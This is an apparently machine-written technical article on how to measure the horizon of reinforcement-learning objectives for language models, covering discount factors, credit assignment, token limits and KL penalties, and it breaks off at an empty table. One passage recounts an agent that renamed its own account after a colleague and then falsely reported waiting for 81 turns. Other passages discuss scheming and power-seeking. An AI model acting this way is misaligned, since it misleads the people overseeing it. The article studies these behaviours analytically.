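# How to measure the effective horizon of reinforcement learning objectives for language models

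## What a horizon is in reinforcement learning for language models

Reinforcement learning trains a system by letting it act, scoring the result, and adjusting the system so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. Developers apply it to large language models after the main phase of training on text, to make them follow instructions, solve mathematical problems, write code and operate software. The horizon of a training setup is, roughly, how much later a score can come and still affect whether training makes a choice, such as writing a word or running a command, more or less likely. A chatbot graded separately on each reply has a short horizon, while an agent that works on a codebase for an hour and gets a single grade at the end has a longer one.

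"Horizon" can refer to several quantities that can differ, and people measure them in units with no fixed conversion between them. Two engineers can therefore inspect the same training run, report horizons of 40 and 20,000, and both be right.

### A coding agent

Suppose a language model works as a coding agent. It receives a bug report and access to a repository, and it works in turns. In each turn the model writes some text, usually reasoning followed by a command or an edit. A program executes the command, and the model reads the output. The agent takes 40 turns and generates 500 tokens in each, for a total of 20,000 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of a word). After the last turn, an automatic test suite runs. The agent gets a reward of 1 if the tests pass and 0 if they fail, and no reward before that. The developers sample eight attempts at the same bug, and two pass. The maintainers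 merge one of the passing patches, and three months later it causes a failure in a situation that no test covered.

These numbers are typical, perhaps a little low. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026), runs average 28 steps on SWE-bench (a benchmark of real GitHub issues) and 33 on TerminalBench (tasks in a command-line terminal), and some reach 200. Zhang's survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) cites one SWE-bench setup in which agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens.

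### States, actions and returns

In the textbook setup, an agent in some state picks an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state. Its policy gives each possible action a probability in each state. In the thermostat example from *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), the state is the room temperature, the action is heater on or off, and the reward is 1 at every step where the room is within two degrees of the target.

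Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, define the same parts for a language model. The state is the prompt plus everything the model has written so far. The action is the next token. The policy is the model itself, since a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. An episode, the stretch of behaviour over which rewards add up, runs from the first token to an end marker or a length limit. The main difference from the thermostat is the reward, which is typically zero at every token except the last. Han and Hu (2026), in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*, describe this as a decision process of indefinite length with no discounting. The length limit matters in their account because, without some guarantee that generation stops, the expected reward might not be well defined.

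When a model writes a single answer, the next state is the old state plus the new token, and all the randomness comes from the model's choice of tokens. The coding agent also reads test logs and error messages. These become part of the state, but they are not actions, so training does not make the model more or less likely to write them. The agent's episode spans all 40 turns and ends with the test result.

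The return from a given step is the sum of the rewards from that step to the end of the episode:

G_t = r_t + r_{t+1} + … + r_T

A setup may also multiply each reward by a discount factor, gamma, for each step of delay. Language model training usually sets gamma = 1, which means no discounting. For the coding agent, only one term in the sum can be nonzero, so without discounting the returns from token 1 and token 19,000 are the same, either 1 or 0 depending on the test results.

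### How a reward changes the model

A return on its own does not tell a training algorithm much. A pass on a trivial bug shows little about the choices along the way, while a pass on a bug that defeats most attempts shows more. So algorithms work with the advantage, which compares an action with what the model does on average in the same state:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Here V(s) is the expected return from state s, and Q(s, a) is the expected return after taking action a there. With a pass-or-fail reward and no discounting, V is the probability that the tests will eventually pass given the transcript so far, and Q is that probability once the next token is also chosen. Suppose the next token in turn 12 determines which of two files the agent opens, and the model picks each half the time. If opening the right file gives a 50% chance of passing and opening the wrong one gives 10%, then V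 is 0.3, and the two tokens have advantages of +0.2 and −0.2.

The policy gradient is the rule that turns advantages into changes in the model:

∇J = E[ Σ_t A(s_t, a_t) ∇ log π(a_t | s_t) ]

J is the expected return, π is the policy, and ∇ log π(a_t | s_t) is the direction in which to move the model's parameters to make token a_t more likely. The update raises the probability of each token in proportion to its advantage. Lambert explains that a positive advantage raises the token's probability, a negative one lowers it, and an advantage of zero leaves it unchanged.

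Subtracting the average reduces noise without changing the expected direction of learning. The probabilities of all possible next tokens add up to 1, so a push of equal strength on every token, weighted by how often the model picks each, cancels out. Rewards that arrived before a token cancel for the same reason, because they cannot depend on that token. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (Xiao and Zhu, 2026) derives this result. Past rewards can therefore be dropped from the token's update, which is why a horizon only extends forward.

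Nobody knows the true advantages, since that would require knowing the pass probability at each of 20,000 points in each transcript. The simplest estimate compares whole attempts. Two of the eight attempts pass, so the average return is 2/8 = 0.25. Each token in the two passing attempts gets 1 − 0.25 = 0.75, and each token in the six failing ones gets −0.25. This estimate is crude because a failing attempt may well have opened the right file in turn 12, and the token that did so gets the same penalty as the mistake in turn 30 that broke the build. A more elaborate method trains a critic, a second model that predicts the expected return from a partial transcript, and derives a separate advantage for each token from the changes in the critic's predictions.

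### Four quantities under one name

The *reward horizon* of a training objective is how long after an action a reward can arrive and still count toward that action. With no discounting, the coding agent's test result counts in full for the first token, 19,999 tokens earlier. Rewards that arrive after the episode ends don't count. If the agent later fixes another bug in a separate episode, and a tidy refactoring from the earlier job makes the new one easier, the earlier tokens get no credit for it.

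The *credit window* is a property of the estimator. An objective can count a late reward at full weight while the algorithm passes only a small fraction of it directly back to early tokens and relies on the critic's predictions for the rest. Generalized advantage estimation, the standard method for use with a critic, has a setting that controls this split. The window would make no difference on average if the critic were perfect, but with a poor critic, the training signal for early tokens comes largely from the critic's errors. The window can also change while the objective stays the same. *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Ren, Yang and colleagues, 2026) introduces an estimator in which credit fades once per turn instead of the usual once per token, but the objective is still the plain expected final reward.

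Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues proposed the *effective horizon* as an attempt to measure how hard a task is to learn. A task's length is a poor guide to this difficulty. The coding agent's bug takes 40 turns to fix, but one attempt in four succeeds, so a batch of eight attempts will probably include a success that the model can learn from. Another 40-turn task has the same reward horizon, but if only one attempt in 100,000 succeeds, a model could train on it for a very long time without seeing a reward.

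The last quantity depends on which events can influence the reward at all. Joe Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023), a report on whether AI systems might fake good behaviour during training, defines the *incentivized episode* as the span of time after an action that training actively punishes a model for not optimizing over. In a training run from 1 January to 1 July, no update can depend on consequences more than six months after the action that led to them, so the incentivized episode is at most six months and may be much shorter. For the coding agent, the production failure comes three months after the merge. If the run ended within a week of the merge, the failure cannot have shaped that model, even if the objective was undiscounted. The failure can shape the model if the run is still going and somebody feeds incident reports back into the grading.

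The discount factor therefore only partly determines the horizon. Setting gamma to 1 removes any penalty for delay within the sum of rewards, but it does not add the production failure to that sum.

Two other common uses of "horizon" can cause confusion. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of work on long-running agents, defines a task's horizon as the number of sequential decisions or interactions it requires. It distinguishes this from a model's "time horizon", which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes at a fixed success rate. Both measures are useful, but neither shows which rewards counted in training. A model with an eight-hour time horizon could have been trained entirely on ten-minute episodes.

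### Three units

Tokens are the unit in which the model acts and most training code computes. An environment step, or turn, is one model response followed by one reply from a tool, a program or a user. Outside the training loop, clock time passes and the model's actions have consequences, such as changed accounts, sent messages and patches that people merge.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which these measures diverge badly. An agent in a simulated software company has to ask a particular colleague where a repository is. It renames its own account after that colleague, sends the question to somebody else, and then reports for 81 turns that it is waiting for an answer. The run takes 98 actions and 22 minutes, but it makes only two changes outside the agent, the renamed account and the misdirected message, and those two did the damage.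 A run can also take many turns because the agent is failing. Wang and colleagues point out that repeated errors can stretch a twenty-operation task to eighty. The coding agent's 40 turns are likewise the length of its own runs, and a better agent might need 15 for the same task.

Mixing up units can make a horizon calculation badly wrong. With a discount factor of 0.99 per turn, the final reward keeps about two thirds of its weight at the coding agent's first turn. With 0.99 per token, it keeps almost none at the first token. The return depends on the unit because of discounting. Ren and colleagues prove that when gamma is 1, and the rewards and stopping rules are the same, describing a task in turns or in tokens gives the same return. The credit window depends on the unit even then. No conversion factor links 40 turns to three months. Relating them requires tracing how a production failure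 could reach the grader, if it can.

### The order of the procedure

Estimating the horizon starts with the written objective, which gives the discount factor, the unit it applies to, and the point where an episode ends. The objective may also include a KL penalty on each token for departing from a reference model. This gives every token its own reward in an objective that otherwise gives reward only at the end. The horizon also depends on how the algorithm estimates advantages, either with a critic and credit that decays over time or by comparing whole attempts. The result is then converted to environment steps.

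Up to that point, the training configuration and code are enough. Judging how hard the task is to learn also requires sample attempts, and working out which real-world consequences can affect the reward requires knowledge of the grader, the data pipeline and the calendar. The last step is to examine the trained model, because its goals may extend further into the future than its rewards did. Carlsmith says training that puts pressure on a model only over a limited period can still produce one that optimizes over a much longer period, and the configuration file won't show whether this has happened.

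The effective horizon matters for safety because acquiring resources and keeping options open mean giving something up now for a later benefit, so a longer horizon makes them more worthwhile. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (Turner et al., 2019) proves that keeping options open tends to be optimal, and Turner's *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) links the discount rate to whether short-term or long-term power is worth having. How far this carries over to real systems is disputed. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) argues that such theorems do not establish a strong enough claim to support the usual argument for existential risk. In *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, Alparslan (2026) found that behaviour of this kind in a 7-billion-parameter OLMo-3 model rose early in reinforcement learning and then fell below its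 starting rate.

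## Reading the horizon from the discount factor

Reading a horizon from a training configuration starts with the value of gamma, the unit of delay it applies to, and the rule that ends a response. For a language model, the unit is usually one token.

### From gamma to a number of steps

A reward that arrives k steps after an action keeps a fraction γ^k of its value, where γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away keeps 37% of its value and one 300 steps away keeps 5%. The fraction never reaches zero, so the horizon has no obvious end, and people use different conventions for where to set it.

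The most common estimate of the horizon from a discount factor γ is 1/(1 − γ), the sum of all the discount weights 1 + γ + γ² + … An agent that collects a reward of 1 at every step forever has a discounted return of 1/(1 − γ), the same as if it had collected that many rewards at full value and then stopped. For γ = 0.99, this gives 100 steps. Some papers instead use the half-life, log(0.5)/log(γ), which is the delay that halves a reward's value and is about 69 steps for the same γ.

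*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) defines the ε-effective horizon as the smallest number of steps that contains all but at most a fraction ε of the total discount weight. With a constant γ, the weight beyond step k is a fraction γ^k of the total, so the horizon is log(ε)/log(γ), rounded up. For example, γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.05 give a horizon of 299 steps. Leike also proves that if rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the return is on the same scale, ignoring everything past this horizon changes the value of any policy by at most ε. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) uses the same definition to bound the error of an agent that looks only a fixed number of steps ahead.

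The last column below gives the weight of a reward 19,999 steps away, the distance from the coding agent's first token to its test result.

| Gamma | 1/(1 − γ) | Half-life | Epsilon-effective horizon (ε = 0.05) | Weight of a reward 19,999 steps away |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.99 | 100 | 69 | 299 | below 10^−87 |
| 0.998 | 500 | 346 | 1,497 | about 4 × 10^−18 |
| 0.9997 | 3,333 | 2,310 | 9,985 | 0.0025 |
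| 0.9999 | 10,000 | 6,931 | 29,956 | 0.135 |

When γ is near 1, the half-life is about 0.69/(1 − γ) and the 5% horizon is about 3/(1 − γ). Two people reading the same configuration can therefore report horizons that differ by a factor of more than four.

The horizon of OpenAI Five, a system that played Dota 2, has been reported in two ways. Dota 2 is a team video game that lasts about 45 minutes, and the system acted roughly every 0.133 seconds. OpenAI (2018) announced that it had raised γ from 0.998 to 0.9997 during training, and gave these values as half-lives of 46 seconds and five minutes. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) instead multiplied 1/(1 − γ) by the length of a step, which gives 67 seconds and 7.4 minutes for the same two settings.

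The later paper also tested whether a longer horizon helped. The researchers took a skilled agent trained at a horizon of 180 seconds and resumed its training at longer ones. It won more games, with diminishing returns, up to the longest horizons they tried, 6 to 12 minutes. The "five minutes" reported in 2018 falls within that 2019 range when both are calculated with the same formula, so the two figures don't show that the second project looked further ahead throughout. OpenAI also changed gamma during the run, so the horizon depends on the stage of training.

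### When the only reward comes at the end

Language model training mostly sidesteps these conversions. If a response has L tokens and a single reward r at the end, the return from token t is

G_t = γ^(L − t) · r

When γ is 1, every power of γ is also 1, so the coding agent's first and last tokens have the same return. The usual formulas don't give a finite horizon, because 1/(1 − γ) divides by zero and the half-life is infinite. Only the end of the response limits the horizon. Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, point out that with this setting a correct answer of 300,000 tokens is as good as a correct answer of 300.

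The epsilon-effective horizon is defined here but misleading. If 20,000 steps have equal weight, the first 19,000 carry 95% of the total, so Leike's formula for this case gives 19,000. But the coding agent's only reward arrives at step 20,000, and cutting at 19,000 would discard it. The error bound still holds because it measures the loss against an agent that could earn a reward of 1 at every step, and on that scale a single pass is worth only 1/20,000. For a task with one terminal reward, the weight of that reward at a given token is more useful than any share of the total weight.

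The length L is not a setting either. Yang and colleagues note that in classic reinforcement learning the environment usually ends the episode, whereas a language model ends its own response by producing an end marker. If training makes responses longer, the reward horizon grows with them, even if gamma stays the same.

The convention took hold when responses were short. In OpenAI's 2020 paper *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, the model produced one token per time step and received one reward for the entire summary. The summaries of Reddit posts were limited to 24 to 48 tokens. At that length the choice of gamma makes little difference, since even 0.99 per token would have left the first of 48 tokens with 62% of the reward. InstructGPT, OpenAI's 2022 instruction-following model, brought this kind of training to a larger scale. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company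 DeepSeek, later used rewards based on what a program can check, such as whether a mathematical answer is right.

Yang and colleagues wrote in 2026 that nearly all training frameworks for language models set gamma to 1 and that developers rarely explore other values. They cite InstructGPT and DeepSeek-R1 as evidence that the standard setup works, and they consider a gamma of 1 mathematically sound because responses are finite. With this same setting, the reward horizon is more than 2,000 times longer for the 131,000-token SWE-bench runs in Zhang's survey than for a 48-token summary.

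An old argument on the forum LessWrong was about whether "horizon" means anything in this setup. In *on learning to summarize*, the blogger nostalgebraist proposed that annotators mark individual tokens as good or bad instead of judging whole summaries. A commenter described this as OpenAI's method with a horizon of 1. nostalgebraist replied that OpenAI's method had no horizon "per se", because its episodes had a fixed duration and the reward came only at the end. This puzzled the commenter, because the algorithm still had to assign credit over some number of steps, which was the length of the text in OpenAI's method and 1 in nostalgebraist's proposal.

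nostalgebraist replied that an adjustable horizon makes sense in Atari games, where points arrive during play, but that nobody would have a reason to make it shorter than the episode in the summarization work or in the Go-playing program AlphaGo. Shortening it by n steps would just set the predicted value to zero for the first n steps. With a horizon of 1 and nothing else changed, the model would behave like the original model until its last token, which would get credit for the whole summary. The commenter agreed.

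If every episode has the same fixed length, the reward horizon equals that length, and the discount factor gamma is not a useful way to adjust it. Gamma does have an effect when the model can choose when to stop, because discounting makes a long correct answer worth less than a short one.

### A gamma below 1 charges for length

Suppose the coding agent's developers set gamma to 0.9999 per token. The usual conversion gives a horizon of 10,000 tokens, half the length of the run. In a passing attempt, the test result has a weight of about 0.135 at the first token, 0.37 at the start of turn 21 and 0.95 at the start of turn 40.

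The tests still influence what the agent learns to do in its first 20 turns. The test result is the only reward, so even at a weight of 0.135 there is no other reward for the agent to favour over it. OpenAI Five, by contrast, also received rewards during its Dota 2 games for things like kills and accumulated wealth, and a low gamma favoured those over later advantages. With a single reward at the end, discounting mainly favours reaching it sooner. If the agent passes the tests after 10,000 tokens, the result is worth 0.37 at the first token, compared with 0.135 if it needs 20,000.

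The effect of gamma also depends on where the code applies it. The code can compute a separate return for each token, counting back from the end. The first of the 20,000 tokens then gets 0.135 and the last gets 1, so early choices receive weaker updates than late ones. Alternatively, the code can multiply the final score once, by gamma to the power of the response length, and give every token the result, so the first and last tokens both get 0.135. Longer responses score lower either way. A configuration might also apply gamma once per turn, which penalizes the number of turns but not their length. If the algorithm uses a critic, gamma also multiplies lambda in the credit window.

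Some recent methods use similar vocabulary for a weighting that favors early tokens, whereas discounting a final reward favors late ones. *Selective-Advantage Entropy-Adaptive Horizon GRPO* (2026) modifies GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which scores each attempt against other attempts at the same prompt. The modified method gives each token its own discount, based on how uncertain the model was about which token to write, and multiplies the discounts together from the start of the response. A token's weight therefore falls as uncertainty accumulates before it. A parameter called alpha controls the strength of this effect, and setting it to zero gives ordinary GRPO. Putting one of these discounts into 1/(1 − γ) would give a distance from the start of the response, which is unrelated to how late a reward can arrive.

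### How large the charge is

The cost of length has a simple approximate form. Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, let p be the probability of a correct response and L the average length of the correct ones. The discounted objective is then approximately

J ≈ p · (1 − (1 − γ)(L − 1))

A correct response of n tokens contributes γ^(n − 1), which is roughly 1 − (1 − γ)(n − 1) when γ is close to 1. Averaging this over correct responses and multiplying by p gives the formula. Each extra token reduces the reward by a fraction 1 − γ, much like a small fixed penalty per token.

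Whether gamma counts as "close to 1" depends on the length of the response. With a gamma of 0.9999 and correct answers of 218 tokens, discounting reduces the reward by about 2%. At the same gamma, for the coding agent with p = 0.25 and L = 20,000, the approximation gives −0.25, which is impossible when no reward is negative. The exact value is 0.25 × 0.135, or 0.034. Ayoub and colleagues show that the worst-case error grows with the square of the maximum length, so the approximation works only when responses are much shorter than 1/(1 − γ). To limit the reduction to 2% for the coding agent, the developers would need a gamma of about 0.999999.

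When gamma is close enough to 1, discounting should shorten answers without making them less accurate. Ayoub and colleagues prove a version of this using *Blackwell optimality*, an idea David Blackwell introduced in 1962. A policy is Blackwell optimal if it is the best available for every gamma between some threshold and 1. For tasks with a pass-or-fail reward at the end, they prove that such a policy has the highest success rate and, among policies tied for that rate, the shortest correct responses on average. This is because the effect of length shrinks towards zero as gamma approaches 1, so any difference in success rate outweighs it.

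Below the threshold, the training objective can score a worse policy above a better one. Suppose the coding agent could work carefully and pass 25% of the time using 20,000 tokens, or work hastily and pass 15% of the time using 10,000. With a gamma of 0.9999, the careful policy scores 0.034 and the hasty one 0.055, so training favours the hasty one. With a gamma of 0.999999, the careful policy scores 0.245 and the hasty one 0.149, so training favours the careful one. The two policies score the same at a gamma of about 0.99995.

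The proof that a threshold exists assumes a finite set of policies. The difference in discounted score between any two of them is a polynomial in gamma, which can cross zero only finitely many times, so their ranking stays fixed above the last crossing. A model's parameters can take infinitely many values during training, but Ayoub and colleagues note that if the deployed model always picks its most likely token, it has only finitely many possible behaviours. They also give an upper bound on the threshold, but it depends on the number of possible states, which for a language model are all the possible token sequences. This makes the bound far too close to 1 to help anyone choose a value.

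### What happened in training

Ayoub and colleagues went on to test discounting with GRPO. They scored each response as

R = γ^K · (correctness reward) + (formatting reward)

where K is the number of tokens in the reasoning part of the response, which the model writes between special tags. This is the version that gives every token the same discounted score. The final answer and the formatting reward are exempt from the discount for a practical reason. When the researchers discounted the whole response, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, fell by 0.5% to 1.0%. The model sometimes left out tags that the grader needed, or gave an answer that was too short, such as a long integer with zeros missing. They also report that verl, a widely used training framework, discounts both kinds of reward when a user sets gamma below 1.

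A KL penalty also kept the model close to a recent copy of itself, since strong pressure to be brief can teach a model to stop early and lose the ability to reason. Shorter responses provide fewer tokens to learn from, so the researchers adjusted the number of attempts where necessary to give both kinds of run similar token totals.

They set gamma to the lowest value that still matched the training accuracy of the undiscounted run, which they found by bisection search. The table gives results for the two smaller models, averaged over three training seeds and ten evaluation seeds.

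| Task and model | Accuracy, gamma = 1 | Accuracy, discounted | Mean tokens, gamma = 1 | Mean tokens, discounted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GSM8K, Qwen2.5 7B | 91.06% | 91.07% | 218 | 170 |
| GSM8K, Llama 3 8B | 80.87% | 81.07% | 125 | 109 |
| MATH, Qwen2.5 7B | 64.80% | 64.55% | 491 | 385 |
| MATH, Llama 3 8B | 24.48% | 24.75% | 328 | 258 |

Responses became 13% to 22% shorter, and accuracy barely changed. The researchers also trained two larger models, Phi-4 and Qwen2.5 14B, on part of DeepScaleR, a collection of maths problems, and tested them on four other sets. Phi-4's responses were 33% to 43% shorter and Qwen's 14% to 22% shorter. Accuracy on the AMC 2023 problems rose by about ten points for both models. On the Olympiad set it fell by 1.2 points for Phi-4 and 0.4 for Qwen. Some of these tests are small. Phi-4's gain on AIME 2025, from 14% to 19%, is fewer than two extra problems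 out of 30.

The matching accuracy is also partly a result of how the runs were chosen. For each model and dataset, the reported run was the discounted run with the shortest responses among those whose training accuracy was at least as good as the undiscounted run's. The results therefore show that a suitable gamma existed in these cases and saved many tokens, but not that discounting is harmless in general.

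In a separate test on GSM8K with a smaller model, Qwen3 1.7B, lower values of gamma reliably shortened responses but could reduce accuracy. The researchers' explanation is that strong discounting shifts probability towards short responses even when those succeed less often. The gamma at which accuracy starts to fall depends on the model and the problems, so no value can be safely copied from one setup to another. The responses in all of these tests averaged under 1,300 tokens, so the results provide little evidence about agents that write 20,000.

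### What a token limit does

Nearly every setup also has a maximum response length. Ayoub and colleagues used 786 tokens for GSM8K, 2,048 for MATH and 4,096 for DeepScaleR. For the Qwen3 test, they raised the GSM8K limit to 1,536 because responses often hit the limit. With gamma at 1, the maximum length is the only fixed cap on the reward horizon. No token in the DeepScaleR runs could be more than 4,095 tokens away from its reward.

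A discount slightly reduces the return with every additional token, whereas a token limit with gamma at 1 has no effect on the return until the response reaches the limit. If the limit is 4,096 tokens, a response that would have reached the right answer at token 4,200 is cut off without an answer and scores 0, like any other failed attempt. Training can therefore discourage approaches that need many tokens, even without discounting.

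Some methods use this on purpose. Yang and colleagues' ThinkPrune gives zero reward to any response over a cutoff and tightens the cutoff in successive rounds of training. DAPO uses a softer penalty that increases with the overrun. Some versions of GRPO also divide each response's update by its length, which affects long responses separately from gamma and the limit.

For an agent, the effect of a token limit depends on how the training code handles a run that is cut off. With a limit of 15,000 tokens, the coding agent's run would end after turn 30. The patch might already be in place by then, so the test suite could still run on the repository and return a pass. A stricter setup would score the run as 0. Other code might drop unfinished runs from the batch, so the agent would get no penalty for running over and the training data would contain only the attempts that finished in time. If the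 limit also counts the test logs and error messages that the agent reads, the run ends much earlier than turn 30, so this is worth checking.

Training data can be cut into pieces without ending the episode. The machines running OpenAI Five's games sent data for training in pieces of 256 steps, about 34 seconds of play, while the discount horizon was several minutes. The critic's prediction at the end of each piece stood in for the rewards still to come. Language model code can do the same at a token limit, so later rewards still count through the critic's estimate. If the code instead treats the limit as the end of the episode, any rewards after it count as zero.

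## What a per-token KL penalty does to the horizon

Many training setups apply a small penalty at every token when the model diverges from a *reference model*, usually a copy of the model from before reinforcement learning began. The penalty is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models, multiplied by a coefficient called beta. Developers use it to preserve the model's general abilities and to stop it drifting into strange text that happens to score well. The penalty limits how far training moves the model overall, but it doesn't discount distant rewards, even though it applies at every token. How far back each penalty influences earlier tokens depends on where the code adds it.

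### Adding up the penalties

At a single state s, the KL divergence compares the two models' probabilities for the next token:

KL(s) = Σ_a π(a | s) log( π(a | s) / π_ref(a | s) )

It is zero when the two models agree and positive otherwise. Training code usually estimates it from the one token the model wrote, using the log ratio

ℓ_t = log( π(a_t | s_t) / π_ref(a_t | s_t) )

If the model gives a token a probability of 0.5 and the reference gives it 0.4, the log ratio is ln(1.25), or about 0.22 nats (the unit for natural logarithms).

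The probability of a whole response is the product of its token probabilities, and the logarithm of a product is a sum. So the log ratio for the whole response y to a prompt x is

log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) = ℓ_1 + ℓ_2 + … + ℓ_L

Averaging both sides over responses from the trained model shows that the KL divergence between the two models' distributions over whole responses equals the expected sum of the per-token divergences, an identity given in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (Tang and Munos, 2025). The coding agent's transcript also contains test logs and error messages. Their probability, given the command that produced them, is the same whichever model issued the command, so it cancels and the ratio depends only on the 20,000 tokens that the model wrote.

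The identity holds only if every token has equal weight. If the code also applies a gamma below 1 to the penalties, late divergence is penalized less than early divergence, and the total is no longer a divergence between distributions over responses.

### The policy that the objective favours

With an undiscounted reward R for the whole response, the objective is

J(π) = E_π[R] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

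The best policy takes the reference model's probability for each response and multiplies it by exp(R/β):

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(R(y)/β) / Z, where Z = E_ref[exp(R/β)]

To see why, take logarithms and solve for the reward, which gives R(y) = β log Z + β log(π*(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)). Putting this into the objective turns it into

J(π) = β log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*)

The last term is a divergence, so it can only lower the score, and it vanishes only when π equals π*.

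For the coding agent with β = 0.5, exp(R/β) is e² ≈ 7.39 for a passing attempt and 1 for a failing one. This raises the odds of passing from 1:3 to 7.39:3 and the pass rate from 25% to 71%.

Training acts on tokens, so the same policy has to be split up. The probability that π* gives token a after a prefix s is the combined weight of all responses that begin with s and then a, divided by the combined weight of all responses that begin with s. That works out as

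π*(a | s) = π_ref(a | s) · exp( (V(s, a) − V(s)) / β ), where V(s) = β log E_ref[exp(R/β) | s]

V(s) here is the *soft value* of the prefix, which differs from the ordinary expected return. *Soft Policy Optimization* (2025) shows that the soft value ranges from the average reward when beta is very large to the highest available reward when beta is close to zero. At the start of the coding agent's run, it is 0.48 for a beta of 0.5.

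### Why distance drops out

With a pass-or-fail reward, the expectation inside the soft value depends only on p(s), the reference model's chance of passing if it carried on from s:

E_ref[exp(R/β) | s] = 1 + p(s) · (e^(1/β) − 1)

Suppose the coding agent is choosing between two tokens, and the reference model would pass 30% of the time after the first and 20% after the second. With beta at 0.5, the expectations are 1 + 0.30 × 6.39 = 2.92 and 1 + 0.20 × 6.39 = 2.28. The optimal policy raises the first token's probability relative to the second's by a factor of 2.92/2.28, or 1.28. This factor doesn't depend on the token's position, so it is the same in turn 2, 38 turns before the test, as in turn 39.

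*Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) reaches the same soft value by working backwards from the last token. Each step averages exp(V/β) over the next token, takes the logarithm, and multiplies by β. Each step's exponential undoes the logarithm from the step before, so the recursion reduces to the formula above. Discounting would multiply the value by γ at each step, but the KL penalty has no such factor.

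Beta changes the size of the shift in the same way at every position. The table applies the formulas to the coding agent's 25% starting pass rate and to the two rival tokens.

| Beta | Relative shift between the two tokens | Pass rate of the optimal policy | Divergence from the reference (nats) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 1.02 | 29% | 0.004 |
| 1 | 1.13 | 48% | 0.12 |
| 0.5 | 1.28 | 71% | 0.47 |
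| 0.1 | 1.50 | 99.99% | 1.38 |

The shift never exceeds 1.5, the ratio of the two pass rates, because when beta is very small the optimal policy is the reference model restricted to its successful attempts.

The formula above needs a correction when tool output is random. Suppose that after some token the result depends only on a flaky test that passes half the time. The formula gives that point a soft value of 0.72, as if the policy could make the test pass more often, but the right value is 0.5. *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (Zhang, 2026) gives equations that take a plain average over whatever the environment decides and the soft average only over the model's own tokens. These equations also have no factor that shrinks with distance.

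### What the penalty does limit

An agent that always passes has to differ from a reference model that passes a quarter of the time. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) splits the divergence into one part for the balance between good and bad outcomes and a remainder for changes within each group. The remainder is never negative, so the first part is a minimum. If q is the new pass rate and p the old one, that minimum is

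q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))

With q = 1 and p = 0.25, the total KL needed is ln 4, or 1.39 nats, regardless of the run's length. That is about 0.00007 nats per token over 20,000 tokens, and about 0.029 nats per token for a 48-token response with the same starting rate.

The minimum KL does depend on how rare success is. The reference model passes the task from the first section once in 100,000 attempts, so always passing it takes at least 11.5 nats. At a beta of 0.5 the penalty for that is 5.8, far more than the reward of 1, so the optimal policy passes only about 7 times in 100,000. Beta would have to fall to about 0.087 for the optimal policy to pass half the time. A strong penalty can therefore keep a model from learning a long task, but only because the reference model rarely succeeds at it.

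### Inside the reward or inside the loss

These results describe the objective, but the training code may compute something different. The main thing to check is whether the penalty is part of the reward or the loss (the quantity that the code differentiates).

Tang and Munos derive the gradient of the sequence divergence. A change in the model's parameters alters the log ratios themselves, and it alters which responses the model writes. The first effect averages to zero. The second multiplies each token's direction, ∇ log π(a_t | s_t), by the sum of all the log ratios in the response. Log ratios from before token t cancel, just as past rewards do, which leaves

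∇KL = E[ Σ_t (ℓ_t + ℓ_{t+1} + … + ℓ_L) ∇ log π(a_t | s_t) ]

Subtracting βℓ_t from the reward at each token reproduces this, because the return from token t becomes R − β(ℓ_t + … + ℓ_L). An early token is therefore penalized for the later divergence it leads to. If the algorithm uses a critic, the credit window determines how directly these per-token penalties reach earlier tokens, as it does for any reward.

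The original GRPO puts the penalty in the loss instead. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced the algorithm, gives the reason as keeping the advantage calculation simple. The code computes a divergence at each token and differentiates it with the preceding text held fixed. Even a perfect estimate of each token's divergence then gives only

E[ Σ_t ℓ_t ∇ log π(a_t | s_t) ]

With a per-token KL penalty, the terms ℓ_{t+1} to ℓ_L are missing. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves the same omission for a broader family of penalties. It also points out that out-of-date samples don't cause the omission, which remains even when the model being trained wrote every token.

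Suppose the coding agent writes a token in turn 12 with a log ratio of 0.1, which leads it into an unfamiliar approach where the later log ratios add up to 2. With beta at 0.5 and the penalty in the reward, the return from that token in a passing attempt is 1 − 0.5 × 2.1 = −0.05, so the penalty outweighs the reward for passing. If the penalty is in the loss instead, that token's penalty is 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. This setup can have two horizons, because the test result counts toward the update for a token 19,999 places earlier, while each penalty counts only toward the update for its own token.

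The loss version can also have an unintended gradient. The gradient of the plain log ratio is zero on average, so it adds noise without restraining the policy. GRPO uses a less noisy estimate, 1/ρ − 1 + log ρ, where ρ is the ratio π/π_ref. Its gradient is (1 − 1/ρ) ∇ log π, and Tang and Munos show that on average this minimizes the divergence with the two models swapped, KL(π_ref ‖ π), at each token. This still pulls the model towards the reference, but when combined with a reward it leads to a different final policy than KL(π ‖ π_ref) would.

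*A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron et al., 2025) tested all four combinations on Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B with MATH problems.

| Estimate | In the reward | In the loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
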